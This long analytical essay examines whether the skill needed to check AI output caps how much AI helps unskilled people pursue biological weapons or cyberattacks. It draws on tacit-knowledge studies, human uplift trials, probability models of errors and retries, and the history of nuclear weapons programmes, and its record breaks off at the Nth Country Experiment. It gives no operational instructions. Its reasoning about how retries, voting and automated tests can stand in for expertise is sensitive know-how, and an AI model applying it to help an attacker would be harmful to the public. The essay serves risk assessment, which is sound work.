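# Does the need to check AI output limit how much AI helps unskilled attackers?

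## The argument and the ideas behind it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer technical questions that once required a specialist. Governments, AI companies and security researchers worry that people with little training will use these systems to make biological weapons or break into computer networks. One common reply is that the systems make mistakes, which a specialist will often notice but an untrained person may miss and build into the work. If that is right, it limits how much AI can help unskilled attackers, who would still need hands-on know-how to make a weapon.

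AI models' high test scores seem to count against the limit, but results from untrained users seem to support it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result from the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories. One model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even within the experts' own specialities. In the paper's own study, people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, some with several leading models of 2025 and some with only the internet. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, but the models often scored higher alone than these users did with them. When users with AI said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time. Many seem to have had a better answer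 available and failed to recognise it.

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other resources they would have had, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because it implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift can be zero or negative. It can also be large while the person still mostly fails. Raising accuracy from 5% to 17%, for example, more than triples it but leaves about five in six answers wrong.

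A hallucination is false output that an AI presents as fact. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2024) describes asking ChatGPT who he was. The reply listed six books. One had a mistake in its title and a wrong date, one did not exist as far as he could tell, and two were altered titles of books by other people. The false entries were written in the same style as the true ones.

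Verification burden is the time, money and skill a user needs to find out whether an AI's output is right and to fix it if it is not. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) divides the checking of a scientific text into several tasks: finding the main claims and the evidence for each, identifying the author's unstated assumptions, and judging whether the methods suit the question. Looking up a claim mostly takes patience, but an untrained reader is likely to struggle with unstated assumptions, because spotting them takes some knowledge of the field.

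Checking also tends to cost more than generating. In *VEX-Bench* (2026), a study of AI-written misinformation, an article from one Anthropic model cost 1.4 cents to produce and an estimated 17.9 cents to fact-check with an AI agent, an AI model that uses tools and acts over many steps. For the cheapest generators, checking cost more than 100 times as much as generating. The check was still cheap in absolute terms because the evidence is on the web, where software can search for it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, models the cost of verification as rising with the wait for feedback and the scarcity of expertise. A laboratory experiment involves a longer wait and scarcer expertise than checking a news article.

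Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, use a probability model to show that a fixed amount of checking gives less assurance as the output grows, and that this assurance is most fragile when errors are rare. If an answer makes fifty claims and one is false, a reader who checks five at random will miss it nine times in ten. *The Checking Problem* (2026) found in a study of AI for regulated firms that a reviewer has no basis for checking less than everything if the tool gives no indication of its confidence. Making the tool cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share of output that needed review to 49%.

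### Tacit knowledge

Checking AI output often takes skill that people struggle to write down, a kind of skill that philosophers and sociologists of science were studying long before chatbots existed. The chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi began *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier paper *Tacit Knowing* (1962) gave the examples of swimming and cycling, in which a cyclist keeps her balance but cannot say how. He also pointed out that people can pick a familiar face from a huge crowd but usually cannot explain how. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people acquire by practice or by working with others and cannot fully put into words, while explicit knowledge can be written down and used by someone who has only the text.

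Recognising a face is the more useful example here because it is a kind of checking. People use tacit knowledge to judge results as well as to produce them. A baker, for example, can press a loaf and tell that it needs ten more minutes.

Collins came to the subject by studying how physicists copied a laser. In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, and laboratories in Britain set out to build their own. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed staff at seven British laboratories and later at five in North America. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried and the literature was by then considerable. The laboratories that succeeded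 had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, sometimes repeatedly, or had exchanged staff with it. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one, and both failed.

The missing detail could be as small as the length of one wire. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) retell the case of a laser whose circuit diagram showed a capacitor with a lead running to the laser's top electrode. The capacitor was about the size of a car battery, so a builder with only the diagram would stand it on the bench. That made the lead too long, which gave it too much inductance (opposition to a change in current), and the laser did not work. Builders who had spent time with a working laser copied its odd-looking frame, which held the capacitor upside down just above the electrode, so their lasers could work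 even if they had never thought about inductance.

Written instructions could also make a job seem to need more precision than it did. One laboratory received a set of equations for the shape of its electrodes, got the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, and found this impossible. An American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail with complete success.

Collins accepted that someone might yet build the laser from published sources, and he thought the field suited his thesis unusually well because it was so new. Scientists also left some details out of their papers deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that an article always contains enough to show that its authors did the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

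That mixture of secrecy, oversight and real inability to explain is a reason to divide tacit knowledge into kinds. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to see one pattern in all his cases. Collins had already proposed three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010): relational, somatic and collective. AI affects each kind differently.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but have not, perhaps because they are keeping it secret or do not realize that the other person needs to be told. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins says that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was of this kind. An AI can supply it once someone has written it down where the model can learn from it. Collins and Thorne argue that such knowledge circulates first in conversation among specialists and reaches print later, which leaves models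 weakest at the front of research. The lag should matter less for a technique that many laboratories have used for decades. Unlike a printed article, an AI can also respond to a user's description or photograph of a particular set-up. But a laser builder who does not suspect that the lead is the problem will not think to mention it. A photograph might reveal the problem if the model can recognize it.

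Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science could in principle describe it in full, but a full description of balance would not keep a beginner upright. Pictures and video can show what a good attempt looks like, and an AI might comment on a bad one, but the beginner has to learn the rest through practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial in which some beginners had AI and the internet and others had only the internet. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This is consistent with beginners needing to see the work done by hand, though the ranking alone doesn't prove it.

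Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group or a society, and people pick it up by living or working inside it. Examples include the rules of a language and how to ride a bicycle in traffic, where drivers share unspoken expectations. Collins also uses the example of a master baker, arguing that a machine can do much of the baking but cannot judge how much variation in a finished loaf is acceptable. He holds that nobody can put this kind of knowledge into words "as far as we can foresee", which allows that someone eventually might. Collins and Thorne add that language models lack access to the closed groups where specialists talk, but concede that a model able to follow speech might one day gain that access.

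Collins also argues that "language contains practice", meaning that someone who spends long enough talking with a group of specialists can pass for a member under questioning without having done the work. If so, people might learn more know-how from conversation than from a manual, and AI might help more than his laser study suggests. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, goes further and argues that language models can acquire a form of tacit knowledge. Neither point settles how much an attacker gains. Passing for a laser physicist in conversation is very different from getting a laser to fire, and a model with tacit knowledge can still convey only what it can put into words or pictures.

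### The five premises

Researchers have applied this thinking to AI in both hacking and biology. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024) found in an early experiment that AI helped beginners write working code faster, but that they were poorly equipped to check for false or misleading output. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biodefence at George Mason University, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that users who don't know enough biology cannot evaluate the guidance AI gives them. The full argument has five premises.

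1. AI output on hard tasks is sometimes wrong.
2. The errors matter to the result.
3. Finding and fixing them takes skill.
4. Unskilled attackers lack that skill.
5. They cannot get it from the AI, from a test or from another person.

The conclusion is that AI may help an unskilled attacker, but only up to the first error that the attacker can neither notice nor fix.

The first premise was plainly true of the models that Hong and colleagues tested in mid-2025, which frequently suggested wrong genetic sequences and laboratory materials. The second holds only for some errors. For example, the mistaken warning that electrodes need precise machining did not hinder the people who used banister rail. How much a given error rate hinders a person also depends on how many steps the task has and how many times they can retry.

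Premise 3 treats telling whether something works and finding out why it doesn't as one task, but a person may be able to do the first and not the second. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins recalls that anyone could tell when a TEA laser was working, because the beam was strong enough to make the laboratory wall smoke, but that it was hard to find out why one wasn't working. He had planned to compare the laser with early gravitational wave detectors but could not, because physicists were still arguing over whether a working detector should be detecting anything. A beginner could therefore tell that the laser had failed, but not whether the detector had.

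The fourth premise assumes that skilled people catch the errors, although it looks true by definition. *EduPanel* (2026) planted mistakes in AI ratings of teaching videos and asked experts to review them. The experts caught 44% of the mistakes and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Rating a lesson depends on judgement, so these figures may not apply to work in a laboratory or on a computer network. They are still a reason not to compare novices with an expert who catches every error.

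Most of the dispute is over premise 5, because the argument holds only if all three workarounds fail. One workaround is to check the output with AI, by asking a second model or asking the first to explain its answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 83% of the participants with AI attempted some verification, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. The participants with AI were still much more confident than their accuracy justified.

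An automatic test can also show whether a step worked without a skilled person to judge it, and software offers many such tests. An AI can write code, run it, read the result and revise the code, a cycle known as a compile-and-test loop. Physical work offers fewer of these checks, and they often come late. The smoking wall was one, but when a laser failed, it gave the builder no clue about the lead.

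Attackers may not need skill themselves if someone else has already applied it for them. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* describes "script kiddies", hackers who understood little about computers and ran tools that others had written. People disagree about whether AI can now supply the skill in biology. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that treat the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security.

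### Errors and missing know-how

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley makes a second claim that does not depend on the first two premises. She argues that a beginner would find even error-free instructions hard to use, because they remain explicit knowledge and confer neither laboratory skill nor the ability to adapt a procedure to local conditions. This argument rests on tacit knowledge alone, so unlike the argument from errors, it would still hold if AI never made a mistake.

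The two barriers, the need for tacit knowledge and the need to verify advice, can occur separately. Correct advice on riding a bicycle is short and takes almost no effort to check, but a beginner who has read it still falls off, because riding depends on tacit knowledge.

By contrast, checking whether the books in a chatbot's list of references exist takes only a library catalogue, some patience, and skills a reader could learn from a page of instructions. It is still a burden, even for experts. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes specialists who overlooked bibliographic details while reviewing AI answers about research papers. It suggests that they did not know invented citations were a common fault, and that checking each one was a chore when time was short.

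The distinction matters when forecasting the effect of better AI, because software that looks up every reference would remove the burden in the second case, but the cyclist would still have to practise.

### A cap or a delay

"Capped" can mean several things, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean. A permanent cap would hold however long the attacker tried and however good the model became. A delay means the attacker eventually succeeds, but later than an expert would. A cap could also hold for the models of a given year and loosen as better ones appear.

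The history of tacit knowledge in science is better evidence for a delay than for a permanent cap on how much AI helps. Russian physicists measured the quality factor of sapphire, roughly how little energy a crystal loses as it vibrates, and expert physicists in Western laboratories first repeated the result in the summer of 1999, about 20 years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, attributes at least some of the wait to missing tacit knowledge. Most of the laser builders also succeeded once they had visited a laboratory with a working laser. An attacker who has to stay hidden cannot easily arrange such a visit, so a delay that was temporary in open science might last for as long as the attacker stays hidden.

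Some parts of the barrier may also last longer than others. Errors in AI output become rarer as models improve, and models gain access to relational knowledge as people write it down, so these parts should weaken. Somatic skill comes with practice, which takes time and materials, so the need for it looks more like a delay than a permanent limit. Collective knowledge is the part most likely to be permanent, at least for a person working alone, though Collins declines to predict what a later science might explain.

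### Which evidence bears on which premise

Question-and-answer tests are mainly evidence about the first premise. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a new model's virology scores and states that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. A model that scores well makes fewer errors on such questions, but the test doesn't measure what a beginner would do with the errors that remain.

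Trials with people test the conclusion directly because they measure uplift. Hong and colleagues ran theirs in a wet lab, where people handle living or chemical material. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) describes the same kind of trial for hacking, done for the UK's AI Security Institute with people below expert level. But a success rate alone does not show which premises held. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) asks AI developers to publish scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the two together score lower than the AI alone, performance is being lost when the person chooses what to believe. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage of the work. Researchers could then test premises 2 to 4 by checking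 whether the errors mattered and whether beginners found them.

The most direct evidence on premise 5 comes from AI agents that check their own work. If an agent can detect and repair its own errors, the user's lack of skill no longer matters for that task. Past weapons programmes provide evidence on premises 3 and 4. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, concluded from several of them that gathering the relevant information and expertise was not enough for success. However, those programmes ran without modern AI, so they cannot show whether a model could now supply what was missing. Reports of real misuse test all five premises at once, but they cover only detected cases, and an attacker who gave up after a bad answer may leave nothing to report.

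## How errors, tests and retries combine

An AI model that is wrong one time in ten may be nearly useless for one job and good enough for another, depending on how many steps the job has, when mistakes are found and what it takes to try again. Suppose a job has n steps, and a person working from AI advice gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps. The numbers that follow illustrate how these factors combine and are not estimates of anyone's chance of finishing a real project.

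If the person can check nothing until the end, all n steps have to be right in the same run, which has probability p^n. With ten steps, 35% of runs succeed at p = 0.9 and only 2.8% at p = 0.7. Someone who starts over after every failed run needs n/p^n step attempts on average to get one correct run, or about 29 at p = 0.9 and about 354 at p = 0.7.

With a perfect check after each step and no penalty for retrying, the person can repeat each step until it passes before moving on. Each step then takes 1/p attempts on average, so the whole job takes n/p, or about 11 attempts at p = 0.9 and 14 at p = 0.7. The worse AI model adds about three attempts, compared with more than 300 without the checks.

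Most checks miss some errors. Suppose a check catches 80% of errors and never rejects good work. If each try at a step has a 70% chance of being right (p = 0.7), then of every 100 tries, 70 are right and pass, 24 are wrong and fail, and 6 are wrong but pass. So 70 of the 76 tries that pass, or about 92%, are right. If a job takes ten such steps and every step has passed its check, the finished job is right about 44% of the time.

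| Check after each step | Finished job right, p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 35% | 90% |
| Catches 20% of errors | 5% | 43% | 92% |
| Catches 80% of errors | 44% | 80% | 98% |
| Catches all errors | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a novice catches 20% of errors and an expert 80%. Both figures are arbitrary, and the second may be too high, since experts missed more than half of the planted mistakes in the EduPanel study. At p = 0.7, the expert succeeds 44% of the time and the novice 5%. With an AI model at p = 0.9, the novice reaches 43%, about the same as the expert using the worse model. An automatic test that catches 80% of errors would help the novice just as much, by moving them down a row in the table. Better models and better checks can therefore both substitute for skill. At p = 0.99, the novice succeeds 92% of the time and the expert 98%, but the gap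 widens again on longer jobs, to 45% against 82% over a hundred steps.

### When p is not constant

The formula p^n assumes that each step succeeds independently and with the same probability. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that AI agents behave roughly this way over time, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. By 2026 Ord had concluded instead that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the usual success curves cannot support this conclusion either, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve.

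Zhao also tested the assumption directly. In four experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to explain the largest part of the drop. If p falls as n grows, a calculation that takes p from short jobs overestimates the chance of success on long ones.

Errors can also cluster. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an early coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain part of that difference. When errors cluster, more jobs finish without an error than p^n predicts, but a job that has gone wrong is harder to rescue.

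### Producing an answer and checking one

The share of errors a person catches depends on the task as well as the person. Wei's *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* describes how some tasks are much easier to check than to do. It gives the example of sudoku. A person can check a finished grid in about a minute without being good at solving sudoku. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Software can instantly multiply two huge prime numbers, but someone who sees only the product may have no practical way to tell that it has exactly two prime factors.

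The difficulty of a check also depends on what it has to establish. Confirming a particular fault is often easy once somebody has pointed it out, but confirming that there are no faults can mean looking everywhere. A novice may therefore be able to confirm the faults an AI points out but not be able to tell whether any others remain.

A person with no skill can sometimes check an answer by asking again and seeing whether the answers agree. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system that asks for each step repeatedly until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong would typically fail after about a hundred. When the system required a lead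 of three votes, a small, cheap model made every move correctly.

The voting formula from Meyerson and colleagues can be applied to the ten-step job. Suppose p = 0.7 and one wrong answer competes with the right one. Accepting an answer once it leads by three votes makes each step about 93% reliable and the whole job about 47%, slightly better than the check that catches 80% of errors. Requiring a lead of ten votes raises the whole job above 99%. Meyerson and colleagues also calculate that the cost grows exponentially with the number of steps between votes, much as n/p^n grows faster than n/p.

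The puzzle suited the method, though. Voting works only where the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. The prompt contained a known winning strategy, so the model only had to apply it. Its mistakes were also close to random. When the team ran it twice on 10,000 sampled moves, it never got the same move wrong in both runs.

### Errors that come back on every retry

An AI agent that has failed a task once is unlikely to succeed on the next try. The research organisation METR has AI agents attempt software tasks several times each. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that in 83% of these sets of attempts, the agent either succeeded every time or failed every time. If success depended only on task length and luck, the figure would have been about 60%.

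Bay and Yearick (2026) explain in *When More Sampling Hurts* why this limits voting. The more answers a model produces, the more likely it is that at least one is right. But on some problems the model's most common answer is wrong, and extra votes only make that answer more likely to win. Bay and Yearick conclude that the bottleneck is recognising a right answer. A perfect automatic check removes that bottleneck if the model can produce the right answer at all.

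Suppose one step in ten is of a kind the AI always gets wrong. A ten-step job then has a 35% chance of containing no such step. In the other 65% of jobs, a person who can only retry never finishes, even with a perfect check and unlimited retries. They need a diagnosis, as the builders of the TEA laser did, and an expert may know what to suspect.

AI agents also have trouble recovering from errors. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 56 of them, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so resuming from an earlier point would have repeated it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the same false belief. The sample contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

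A novice might still get past a recurring error by asking a different model, or by asking the AI for possible causes and testing them one at a time. With the second approach, the novice doesn't have to diagnose the error. It works if each test takes little time and money and the true cause is on the list.

### Tests that measure the wrong thing

If a check catches 80% of errors and its misses are random, running it twice catches 96%. That raises the chance of getting the ten-step job right at p = 0.7 from 44% to 84%. Running the check again adds nothing if it always misses the same kind of error. Someone who judges bread by the colour of the crust will pass a loaf that is raw in the middle however often they look at it. An expert is more likely to know what a test leaves out and to add a second test that covers it.

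Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this in software. They had models write programs repeatedly until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much fuller set on the programs that had passed. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the first set but failed the second. Some of those models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a strong model at the time, with any number of retries. When a false pass was penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten, even if computing was free. Problems that take many tries tend to be hard, so a late pass is more likely to be false.

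These models are old, but the reasoning does not depend on their age, because retrying cannot remove errors that the test never detects. The result also limits how far a check can replace a good model, because a pass from the same test is less trustworthy when the work being tested is worse.

Tests can also reject good work. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) describes software tests that reject correct programs. In the ten-step job, this does less harm than accepting bad work. If an otherwise perfect check rejected a fifth of good work, the number of step attempts at p = 0.7 would rise from 14 to 18. But a novice may lose more than those four attempts by "fixing" something that was already right.

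A second AI used as a checker may share the first one's blind spots. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that it often will, and that this gives the user false confidence. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using AI agents for research in economic theory, gives the example of a flawed lemma that would go unnoticed because both the AI proposing the proof and the AI attacking it accept the lemma. Neither work measures how often this happens, and how much a second AI helps a novice depends heavily on that.

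### What a failed test costs

The count of 14 attempts ignored the time and other resources that retries use, of which time is the simplest to add. If each attempt and its check take a minute, 14 of them take about a quarter of an hour. If they take a week, the job lasts more than three months. The odds of success are the same in both cases, but a person making one-minute attempts has far more chances to learn in the same period.

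If a person has a perfect check but only enough materials for fifteen step attempts, they finish the job 72% of the time at p = 0.7 and almost always at p = 0.9. Their skill, or the quality of the AI, matters again because they can't keep retrying until every step works.

A failed step may also ruin the work done before it. If every error sends the person back to the beginning, a perfect check only saves them from continuing a job that has already failed. At p = 0.7, they then need about 115 step attempts on average, compared with 14 when earlier work survives and 354 when nothing is checked until the end. Saving a copy of a file prevents this kind of loss, but many physical processes have no equivalent.

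Some failures end the attempt, such as an injury, an arrest or detection by the authorities. If every try at a step carries a 2% chance of such a failure, a person with perfect checks finishes 75% of the time at p = 0.7 and 80% at p = 0.9. With no checks until the end, the person finishes 11% and 61% of the time. Late checking lowers the odds because the person has to repeat more steps, and each try is another chance to be hurt or caught. An expert needs fewer tries and probably runs a lower risk on each.

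Wang and colleagues give a similar example in which errors can go unnoticed for a while. Each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of ending the run. About 10% of runs survive a hundred steps without correction, compared with about 60% if the system has a 25% chance per step of correcting an error. These numbers are illustrative too, but the example shows that an error need not end the run if someone finds it early.

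### Checking as the bottleneck

The comparison so far uses the number of step attempts, but economists who study AI at work often count the checker's time, which can reverse the result. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues assume that running the AI costs nothing and that a worker spends a fixed time on each request and check. Under those assumptions, checking every step of the ten-step job takes about 11 checks on average at p = 0.9, while checking only the final result, and rerunning the whole job after each failure, takes about 3. At p = 0.7 the figures are 14 and 35. The two methods break even at a p of about 0.77, and above that, checking only the final result takes less of the worker's time.

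This suits only work where each attempt uses almost no time, money or materials and the user can easily tell whether the final result is right. Demirer and colleagues assume a worker who recognises success, but the argument about novices is that they may lack this ability.

Studies of office work make a similar assumption. *GDPval* (Patwardhan et al., 2025) compares AI models with professionals on realistic tasks. In one of its calculations, an expert reviews the AI's work and does the task by hand if the work is not good enough. OpenAI announced that such models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) contrasts this with the result after review and rework, when GPT-5, a 2025 model, made the experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster. Even if the model had never been wrong, review time would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

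These figures support the idea that checking limits what people get from AI. But the limit here is the time of an expert, who can always do the job unaided instead. For a task a novice could never do alone, the same formula gives no finite answer. However, a novice with nothing else to do may mind spending a hundred hours on checks much less than a firm would, provided they can carry out the checks.

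The table also assumes that people keep checking as carefully when the AI improves. Lijo argues that a sensible worker checks less as errors become rarer, so a better model makes the work faster but no more accurate, at least until checking stops being worthwhile. A worker who trusts the AI too much is faster still but lets more errors through. In an experiment with AI reviewers, Lijo told them that a drafter's error rate was a tenth of the true rate. They checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they knew the true rate, and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

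People may respond differently, but overconfident novices like those in the study by Zhang and colleagues could make the same mistake. In the ten-step job, someone who uses a model at p = 0.7 and catches 80% of its errors succeeds 44% of the time. If they switch to a model at p = 0.9 and stop checking, they succeed 35% of the time.

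## State weapons programmes

Several governments have tried to build nuclear or biological weapons with large budgets, trained scientists and sometimes documents from a country that had already succeeded. Many took years longer than they expected, and some failed. If they struggled because the documents left out necessary know-how, a person relying on written advice from an AI may face the same obstacle. But secrecy, bad management, sanctions and lack of political interest also slow programmes down, and most programmes faced several of these at once.

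### The first atomic bombs

In a 1995 paper reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked whether the world could "uninvent" nuclear weapons. The ability to build a bomb lasts as long as the files do if written knowledge is enough, but if builders also need tacit knowledge, the ability fades when people stop practising. A later generation would then have to reinvent much of it, even with the files.

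The first evidence comes from Los Alamos, which designed the American atomic bombs of 1945. Its physicists started with the basic idea of the weapon and most of the nuclear physics. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised Edward Teller not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once there was enough plutonium. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000.

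Some of that growth had little to do with tacit knowledge. The laboratory took on plutonium purification, which the original plan had left out. Its worst setback came in 1944, when researchers discovered that plutonium from reactors differed from the tiny samples studied earlier, and the laboratory had to abandon one of its designs. The missing knowledge was explicit, because once someone had measured the difference, others could learn of it by reading.

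Many of the other problems lay in making parts and materials that nobody had made before. In an article for The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote that technological skill turned out to matter as much as nuclear physics. They also acknowledge that some of what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge from metallurgy and engineering, which they might have found in books.

### What experienced designers knew

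MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s designers had computer programs of up to a million lines for simulating explosions, but they did not fully trust them. Designers called a prediction "pretty good" if the measured result came within 25% of it. Sometimes a program gave the right answer and nobody knew why. New designers took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to become fully trained. One designer tried to put the necessary knowledge into a classified textbook but gave up.

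Much of this skill lay in checking. Designers had to know which parts of a computer program's output to believe, and senior colleagues reviewed what junior ones proposed. For each type of weapon, factories sent in 150 to 200 queries a month about parts with nicks or scratches, and a designer had to judge whether the damage mattered.

A nuclear test usually settled whether a weapon worked, but if it failed, there was still plenty of room to argue about why. Builders of the TEA laser had the same difficulty explaining failures. Without tests, even the experts' judgement seems to have become less reliable. The United States stopped testing for about three years from 1958, and staff came to rely more on their computer programs. One of them recalled that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, one test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated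 how ageing affected their weapons, and staff lost confidence in the programs.

Many of the people interviewed had a reason to stress judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear testing and the case for testing is stronger if calculations are not enough. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered, and that the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend their programs, did not dispute this.

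I find it harder to dismiss a second doubt, which the two sociologists raise themselves.

The designers had spent their careers on advanced weapons with little margin for error. Simpler, heavier weapons tolerate more error, so judgement may matter less in designing them.

### Copying a weapon that already existed

According to the dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected, later countries did not develop weapons much faster than the first country did. They should have been much faster if documents were enough.

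| Country | Work began | First test | Years | Help with the design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Diagram and description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | None known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | Little, and no contact with experienced designers |

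The Soviet documents came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet bomb project, said his team still had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. He had to justify wanting as many as 70 people for his design centre, and he eventually needed many times that number.

Besides information, Britain had more than twenty scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs. Some of them helped write a manual from memory so that Britain could skip the work already done there, but it still had to repeat most of it. A 1944 plan called for fewer than 400 staff in the whole atomic research establishment, but by 1952 the programme had over 5,000, more than 1,000 of them working on the weapon.

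Britain took a year longer than the Soviet Union to build an atomic bomb, despite having more contact with experienced people, which suggests that such contact was not what mattered most. But Britain also had less money, and other parts of the British state resisted releasing skilled staff, while Stalin gave his project enormous priority. With so many differences, the two cases cannot show how much the contact helped.

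All five countries also had to produce their own nuclear material, a huge industrial task. MacKenzie and Spinardi say they cannot tell how long the design work alone would have taken.

Livermore, founded in 1952 as a second American weapons laboratory, avoids that problem. It could draw on the existing American stock of nuclear material, and its cleared staff could read the Los Alamos documents. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed. The first was so weak that it left the tower holding the device standing. Livermore had no successful test until March 1955.

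However, Livermore had deliberately tried something new, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Its failures are good evidence that clever people with excellent documents can get a novel design wrong, but weaker evidence of what would have happened if the staff had copied a proven one. Outside the United States, every country's first test seems to have worked, which MacKenzie and Spinardi count as evidence against a strong version of their own view. But those countries had spent years finding their mistakes before the test.

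Pakistan's nuclear programme is the closest case to a test of whether documents alone are enough. American officials said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb China had already tested, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master one part of it. One official reportedly said that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". The programme was secret, so this account relies on what officials and journalists reported.

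From the mid-1970s, Iraq collected published research, computer programs and specialised equipment from Western companies, but it had no bomb by 1991. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress its shortage of skilled people, but Israel had also bombed its reactor in 1981, foreign governments had intercepted some of its purchases, and it had never produced enough nuclear material. Without enough material, even highly skilled designers could not have built a bomb.

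Michael Aaron Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013) reviews much of the same history. It was published in the CIA's journal, though not on the agency's behalf. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower", meaning that it delays a weapons programme but doesn't stop it. Programmes without this knowledge fail more often early on, cost more and take longer. A delay fits the record better than a permanent cap does, since most of the countries that persisted got the bomb.

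Dennis also points out that the need for tacit knowledge can shrink. In the 1930s, laboratories that wanted a cyclotron, an early particle accelerator, often had to hire someone who had worked with its inventor. Today a company can buy an accelerator. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that ready-made technology helps, and add that later programmes gained from knowing that a bomb was possible. But they think Iraq's experience shows that bought equipment still takes skill to use. The loss of such skill has since entered thinking about disarmament. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats it as one part of dismantling a weapons complex for good, along with the complex's materials and institutions.

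### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known counterevidence comes from Livermore itself. In spring 1964 the laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. They had doctorates but no weapons experience, and Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* reports that the laboratory chose them for their ignorance of the subject. They finished in 1967, after about three person-years of work.

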